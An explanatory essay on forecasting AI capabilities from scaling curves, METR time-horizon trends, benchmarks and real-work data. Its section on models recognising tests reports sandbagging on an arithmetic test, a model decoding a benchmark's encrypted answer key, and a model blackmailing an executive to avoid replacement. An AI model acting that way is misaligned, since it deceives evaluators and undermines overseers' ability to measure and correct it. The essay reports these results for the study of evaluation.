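In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported a harder test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

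Over the first 200 steps, a straight line in log compute and an S-shaped curve fitted almost equally well, so the early data couldn't show which curve to use either. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both studies extrapolate to a longer run of the same model, so they don't show how well a small reasoning model predicts a larger one. The base model matters, since the same mathematics training moved the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and coding.

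Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 while lowering pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. A developer worried about an attacker who can try a thousand times would have to forecast pass@1024 separately from pass@1.

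## Can a trend measured under one setup be extended into the future?

The scaling curves in the previous section require figures for training compute, which developers often keep secret. Release dates are public, so many forecasters plot results against time instead and extend the line. A trend over time combines the effects of everything that changed from one model to the next, including compute, data, training methods and often the scaffold and token budget used in the test. Extending the trend assumes that these changes together will keep raising results at the same rate.

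The best-known trend of this kind uses the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### From task times to a doubling time

To measure how long a task is, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. These professionals are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

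Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. For a given β, a higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. The 80% horizon follows in the same way, since log(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39:

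50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These two numbers imply a success curve with a β of about 0.56, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a typical one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model usually works several times faster on tasks it can do.

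Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + m/d

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. METR first estimated d at about 7 months for models from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but they still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement.

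METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth along a straight line comes from the data rather than the method. The next model therefore isn't guaranteed to fall on that line.

### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and strong models mostly fail the longest ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still reduced the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end of its confidence interval from 4.4 times the horizon estimate to 2.3 times.

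This set soon became too easy to measure newer models precisely. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the latest rate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

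The November suite adds much longer tasks, which should let METR measure longer horizons but also makes the new doubling time harder to compare with the old ones. METR had already noted in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, so some of the change from 7 months to 3.6 could come from the tasks rather than the models.

### The token budget changes the slope

Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a low token budget shortens the measured horizon. If the budget shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would move down but keep its slope. A forecast would then have the right growth rate but too low a level.

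The trend's slope also depends on the token budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI measured 80% horizons on its cybersecurity tasks and found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon doubles every 5 months with a small budget. If the slope is 60% steeper with a large budget, the doubling time falls to 5/1.6, or about 3.1 months. A one-year forecast would then be about 5-fold growth with the small budget and 14-fold with the large one.

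Extending both of UK AISI's trend lines by a year takes the horizon from 2 hours to about 11 on the smaller budget, and from 14 hours to about 200 on the larger one. The larger budget's horizon is 7 times as long today and would be 19 times as long next year. Extending the lines back a year gives a ratio of only about 2.6. Someone who measured that ratio then and used it to correct today's low-budget result would get about 5 hours instead of 14.

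Extending the steeper line is also risky. The longest task in UK AISI's suite takes a person an estimated 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon already depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the last task. A fixed budget of 50 million tokens will also eventually become too small. Under UK AISI's power law, a 200-hour task needs between 6 and 14 times as many tokens as a 14-hour one. Unless newer models can do the same work with far fewer tokens, the line will bend downwards even if their skills keep improving.

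UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the low cap, the newest models succeed so often that their horizons are impossible to calculate, so UK AISI keeps the cap in its regular tracking. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The cap also keeps new results comparable with old ones. The low-budget trend is therefore a reasonable index of progress on one fixed test, but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker will be able to do next year.

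METR's trend measures something different: how each model performs under the best setup METR found for it. METR picks a scaffold for each model and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The choice of scaffold may matter little, since METR detected no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds. The token budget probably matters more. Extending METR's line assumes that people will keep using more tokens per attempt as tasks get longer, while extending UK AISI's low-budget line assumes that they won't.

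### Is one doubling worth as much as another?

On METR's plot, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks takes up as much space as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This shows the two steps as equal progress, which is right only if tasks get harder for AI by the same amount whenever the time humans need to do them doubles.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the logistic formula with a flexible curve f that all the models share:

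log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

f turned out to be close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas METR's assumption requires a straight line throughout. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore not much harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. This means a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

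To check whether the new curve was a real improvement on the straight line, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The curve was more accurate on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

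Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself. They estimated each model's ability directly, as α in a fuller version of their formula, and plotted it on METR's scale. The resulting plot was almost identical to METR's, and closer to it than a plot of their own corrected time horizons. METR's line may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

This is a problem for forecasts stated in hours, because f may not stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If f is flat between 40 and 400 hours, a modest gain in ability would multiply the horizon by ten. If f is steep there, the horizon would grow slowly even if ability kept rising at the same rate. METR can find out only by building tasks of that length.

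The human completion times are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact, even when the average comes from very few people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to account for this uncertainty. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

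It makes sense that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. Even a 2.3-fold error in the horizons matters little for some forecasts. It amounts to 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would move the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by only about four months.

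The slope does change if the error grows with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which can't be tested with the public data. Suppose the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. A measured rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 8 would then be four doublings rather than three, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

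### Which part of the trend to extend

A forecaster also has to choose how far back to measure the trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extended for a year, these rates give 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold growth. A longer period includes more models, which reduces noise, but it may also include years when progress had different causes.

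In November 2025, UK AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. This check tests how much the past trend depends on any one model, so it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

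Faster progress on one kind of test may not extend to others. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have used a lot of reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives the model no external tools, but it had only about a year of results on that test from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

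Extending a trend also requires choosing the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. It rejected a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data would lead to very different ceilings.

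That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. Suppose two horizons start at 1 hour and at first double every 4 months, but one keeps doubling at that pace while the other levels off at 1,000 hours. When the first reaches 40 hours, the second is at 38.5, a difference far too small for METR to detect. Two years later, the first is at 2,560 hours and the second is at about 720.

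### Forecasts and outcomes

Few published forecasts are precise enough to check, but the dates for some of them have now passed. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a possible acceleration and chose 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40.

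By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and it had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In METR's November results, the frontier was roughly 40 hours, although on a different set of tasks.

We can compare this with simple extrapolation. Starting from five hours in late 2025, a year of growth at the long-run doubling time of 210 days gives 17 hours, while Greenblatt's 135 days for 2025 gives 33 hours, which is much closer. Extrapolating from recent data worked better in this case, but it will do worse than the long-run trend if progress slows. That could happen once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute and developers can no longer increase the compute spent on it so quickly.

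Some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 software bugs, have been too high and others too low. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) is the most useful for judging the effect of setup because it has separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned systems. Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend in leading models' Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores for the start of 2026.

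The table compares the forecasts with the results. For low elicitation, the result is Opus 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold from the benchmark's creators that gives the model little more than a command line. For high elicitation, it is Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with several attempts per bug and a scoring model to choose among them.

| Elicitation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forecast for early 2026 | Result |
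|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 54% | 74% |
| High | 62% | 87% | 82% |

The forecast was 20 points too low for simple systems and 5 points too high for the best systems. Scores bunch together near 100%, but this explains only part of the difference. The actual odds of success, p / (1 − p), were about 2.5 times the forecast odds for simple systems and about 0.7 times for the best systems.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from letting models use more compute while they work. The forecast was too low for the simple systems, probably because developers trained newer models to reason, use tools and check their work, so these models need less help from a scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent may also differ from the simple scaffolds that Pimpale and colleagues had in mind, which would explain some of the error.

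*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also overestimated the best systems. It had the top score reaching 85% in the summer of 2025, but a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out after GPT-5's release that the top score was about 75%. Progress in the same year can therefore look slower than expected on a benchmark with a maximum score and faster than expected on time horizons, so a forecaster who was wrong about one has little reason to adjust their forecast for the other in the same direction.

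The gap between the simple system and the best system was the hardest thing to extrapolate. It was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the forecasts implied 33 points for early 2026, but the actual gap was about 8. An evaluator who added the old 29-point gap to the simple system's 74% would have predicted an impossible 103% for the best system. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, the gap between small and large token budgets grew over the same period, so evaluators can't assume that elicitation gaps generally shrink and have to measure them again for each new generation of models.

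## Do test results predict performance in real work?

Scaling laws and trend lines forecast scores on tests. Someone who wants to use a model at work, or to defend a network against one, has to go a step further and judge how it will do on tasks that nobody designed as a test. Several conditions change at once in that step, and they don't all push performance in the same direction:

| What changes | In most tests | In real use | Usual effect on performance |
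|---|---|---|---|
| Context | the instructions contain what the model needs | much of it is in old conversations and colleagues' heads | lowers it |
| Goals | fixed and spelled out | partly unstated, and they can change | lowers it |
| Other people | none | the work may depend on them, but they can also answer questions | mixed, probably lower on long projects |
| Quality standards | a script checks the result | a reviewer also wants clear, documented code | lowers it |
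| Opposition | none | defenders notice an attack and respond | lowers it |
| The user | can't help | can correct the model or take over | raises it |

METR's original time-horizon paper tested some of these effects by rating tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, but they improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones. But even the messiest tasks were fairly tidy compared with real projects.

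METR's tasks involve no collaboration and no back-and-forth with a person, though METR (2026) points out that most projects that take people months require them to work together. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager.

Context also changes the human times that METR compares models with. In the same 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

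### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring uses a program to check the result, while holistic scoring measures whether a person who needed the work would accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the code METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project without changes.

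To score the code holistically, METR picked one run per task at random and checked for five kinds of problem: missing functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in quality. It estimated that the code that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person would need for the whole task. Using this code would therefore have saved a company some time, even though the holistic score was zero. With so few tasks, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 15%.

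*Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) describes a larger METR study from March 2026, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for bugs from the benchmark. The maintainers judged whether they would accept each patch. They also reviewed the human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. To adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 34/68, or 50%.

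After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. Averaged over all the models, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejections were for style and readability, but others were for problems the tests had missed, such as patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

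These figures probably overstate the gap for someone who uses a model interactively. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, but considered this result weaker than its others.

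Automatic scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured frontier coding ability, partly because some tests rejected working code and partly because models had seen the tasks in training, which inflates scores. A benchmark score can thus contain errors that partly cancel, and their balance may differ between models, so halving every SWE-bench score would be a poor way to predict what maintainers would accept.

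### Are developers faster with AI?

Most developers work with a model instead of leaving it to work alone, so a company may care more about how much time the model saves than about its success rate. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, discusses a trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved about 20%.

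The trial used tools from early 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Its conditions also favoured people over models, because the developers had years of experience with the projects, the projects were large, and the maintainers had high standards. Developers starting on unfamiliar code might have saved time with the same tools.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 but found it could no longer run the experiment properly. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful.

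In a February update (METR, 2026), developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger because of the missing tasks. Timing had also become harder, since it's unclear which task a developer is spending time on when running several agents at once.

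METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries a design that avoids these problems. In this pilot study, every participant had eight hours of active human time to complete the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster with the help of AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

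Participants in the pilot couldn't hold back the tasks that AI made easiest, and none of them had to work without AI. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task is also scored by the script's running time, and models do best on work with a clean numerical score.

### Work that needs judgement

The recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that a program can't check, such as choosing a research direction, where it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

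In METR's November 2026 results, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

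METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. A design can be competent without being worth running, so these ratings could be accurate even if none of the designs were useful.

Ratings like these are hard to extrapolate. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't translate into a doubling time, and the raters all work for one organisation, so their own taste may affect the result. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A forecast of automated AI research based only on checkable tasks leaves out part of the job, though these ratings don't show that models lack judgement in general.

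### OpenAI's records of its own research

Companies that use their own models can measure success on real tasks directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A department that did four monitoring tasks for every serving task would see a success rate of about 68% (0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25%), while one with the opposite mix would see about 36%. Applying OpenAI's average to another workplace therefore assumes that the workplace has a similar mix of tasks.

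Help from users makes a large difference. In a September report, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A success rate that counts only unaided work would have excluded those tasks. But someone has to notice that the agent needs help, so the assisted rate doesn't measure what the agent could do unattended overnight.

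According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September charts leave out tasks when the company couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. If an agent clearly succeeds at 40 tasks, clearly fails at 40 and leaves 20 uncertain, such a chart shows a 50% success rate, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Work that is hard to judge is especially likely to be left out, so the charts may mostly reflect performance on tasks that are easier to judge.

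### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data contradict forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam compares 80% time horizons for real work, using figures from OpenAI and from Google's documentation for Gemini 4, with the 80% horizons METR would be expected to measure. Naam gets these expected horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

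For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam instead uses the frontier as of 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, and the ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

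A large gap remains even without ECI, which may be the wrong measure to convert. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, OpenAI's 46% implies a 50% horizon of a bit over two hours. METR's November results put the frontier at roughly 40 hours, about 17 times as long.

More importantly, the two sides may be counting different people's hours. METR uses the times of skilled people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the same task will have a much shorter time on OpenAI's scale. In METR's comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider about 2 to 8. This could explain most or even all of the 17-fold gap. The calculation is rough, because METR's ratio comes from a few issues in one organisation's code.

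The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, because some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to test an idea that can't work, or to use data it has no access to. METR checks its tasks to remove such cases. Suppose a share u of the tasks is impossible at every length:

success = (1 − u) × p(t)

Here p(t) is the success rate on possible tasks that take a person t hours. With the same slope as for GPT-5, impossible tasks shorten the horizons by these factors:

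| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times shorter | 2.4 times shorter |
| 15% | 1.6 times shorter | 5.6 times shorter |
| 18% | 1.7 times shorter | 17 times shorter |
| 20% | 1.9 times shorter | no horizon at all |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80%. A small difference in the share of impossible tasks can therefore account for a large part of Naam's ratios, though it hardly affects a comparison at a 50% success rate. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Whether they explain the gap depends on how common they are at OpenAI and Google, which outsiders can't check.

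Impossible tasks could also explain why the 80% horizon grew slowly. At OpenAI, the rise from 23% to 46% multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9. With GPT-5's slope, this equals nearly two doublings of task length in seven months. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's latest doubling time. The calculation assumes the mix of tasks stayed the same. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress, or learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

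Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, but that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compares each company's figure with a benchmark estimate for the same model. A lead might help explain the larger ratios, but a ratio of 133 is about seven doublings, so Anthropic would have to be around two years ahead at METR's current rate.

Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a week of an experienced researcher's work, and METR warns against reading it that way. But 33 is a poor correction factor because the two estimates being compared differ in their tasks, how they measure human time and what counts as success, and nobody has separated these effects. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and METR's trend continued, real work would reach today's benchmark horizons in about 18 months, so the gap is much less reassuring for planning than the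 ratio suggests.

### A network with no defenders

Cybersecurity tests leave out the people who would try to stop an attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AISI, 1 December 2026) reports one such test. The two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. UK AISI had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

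This is strong evidence that the models can find and combine weaknesses in a well-protected network. It is less clear how far the result extends to a real attack, because UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended.

Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 30 steps and that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each one. A model that always succeeds on an undefended network would succeed only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). That may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hit, because the chance of at least one success against ten such companies is about 91%.

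The extra access meant the test skipped part of an attack. The test is still informative about attacks by a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password, who would also start with some access. Because the model was tested without safeguards, the result is more relevant to someone who has stolen the model or found a reliable jailbreak than to an ordinary customer.

Other differences could make real attacks easier. Many companies have weaker networks than this one, and an attacker can spend far more than $168 or have experts guide the model. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on success against real companies. UK AISI considers it support for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. This seems reasonable, since a safety rating should allow for attackers who find ways around the conditions missing from the test. However, it would be poor evidence that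 the models can break into any company for $168.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

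Recognising a test can affect a model's score, though it doesn't have to. In 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test along with a document saying that models which did too well at arithmetic would have that ability removed. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Apollo designed the situation to give the model a reason to fail, so we can infer little about ordinary tests from the size of the drop. But the result shows that a model can do badly on purpose without being trained to hide an ability.

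A model can also score higher by recognizing that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a hard question from the web-research test BrowseComp, guessed that it was being evaluated and worked out which test it was taking. It then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. This would not help with real research questions, which have no answer key. The effect on the score was tiny, because the model did this on only two of more than 1,200 questions.

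The evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they can do. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic later tested the cause more directly by suppressing the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent being in a test, which in some cases increased its misbehaviour.

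Recognising that it is being tested probably has little effect on a model's performance in most capability evaluations, because a model that is fixing a bug has little reason to work differently in a test. The effect matters more in tests of dangerous abilities, because these tests are often easy to recognise and a low score leads to fewer restrictions. Making a test more realistic helps only until models learn to notice the remaining differences from real work.

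### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The ability, or construct, is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or skill at software engineering. A test has good construct validity if its tasks cover the ability well, if scores don't depend much on anything else, and if scores relate to other evidence as we would expect if they reflected the ability. Construct validity is separate from reliability, because a test can give the same ranking every time and still measure the wrong thing.

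SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of software engineering, since nearly half of its 500 bugs come from one project, the web framework Django. Scores also depend on whether a model saw the fixes in training, and METR found that they relate only loosely to maintainers' decisions about whether to accept a patch. The benchmark can still support the narrower claim that a model can write patches that pass its tests.

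Weaknesses like these are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured were contested, as definitions of concepts like reasoning are. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The researchers recommend that benchmark creators define the ability first, choose tasks that represent it, and explain why the scores support their claims.

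A benchmark can be useful even when people disagree about how to define what it measures. People disagree about what intelligence is, for example, but intelligence tests still predict school results fairly well. Buyers and regulators mostly need *predictive* validity, meaning that scores predict outcomes in real use. To measure it, researchers need both scores and real outcomes for the same models, and OpenAI's task records are among the few sources that would allow this.

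Time horizons raise the same issue because they use human working time to measure how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian provide diagnostic plots for checking this assumption and recommend publishing them with any new horizon, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. The assumption also has to hold separately in each field. METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models had trouble reading the screen. A horizon measured on software is therefore a poor predictor of the length of tasks a model can complete in an office program it has to operate visually.

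## What must be reported and checked before a result is extended?

Anyone extending a test result needs to know how the evaluator got it, but published reports often omit this information. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 academic papers that test language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the papers whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% gave the date of the test, and 1.18% reported every setting that applied to the model, such as its reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

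Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so it is hard to tell how outdated the tested models were. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare each paper's main model with the best one available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when a paper gave no test date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and among the 746 papers with a usable stated date it was 3.52. These papers may be unusual in other ways, since dates are far more common in medicine than in coding. The typical paper did test an outdated model, but the estimated size of the gap depends heavily on the test date.

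A paper's results can still be correct for the old model it tested, but readers may be misled if they apply those results to newer models. Many papers encourage this. About half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

### What developers leave out

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes the standard, which its creators refined with comments from 23 outside experts. None of the three model reports fully described its elicitation or specified what result would have changed its conclusions.

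A report can state a test setting and still mislead readers if it doesn't explain how the setting affects scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one right answer. The test's creators later ran both models in the harder format they recommend, which asks for every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden o3's improvement over o1.

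Developers also count attempts differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven companies disclosed about tools and repeated attempts. On cybersecurity challenges, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither tools nor attempts, and the other three companies had reported no tests. A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would score 79% on pass@30 and 46% on pass@12, so a reader who overlooked the number of attempts could easily mistake one model for two very different ones.

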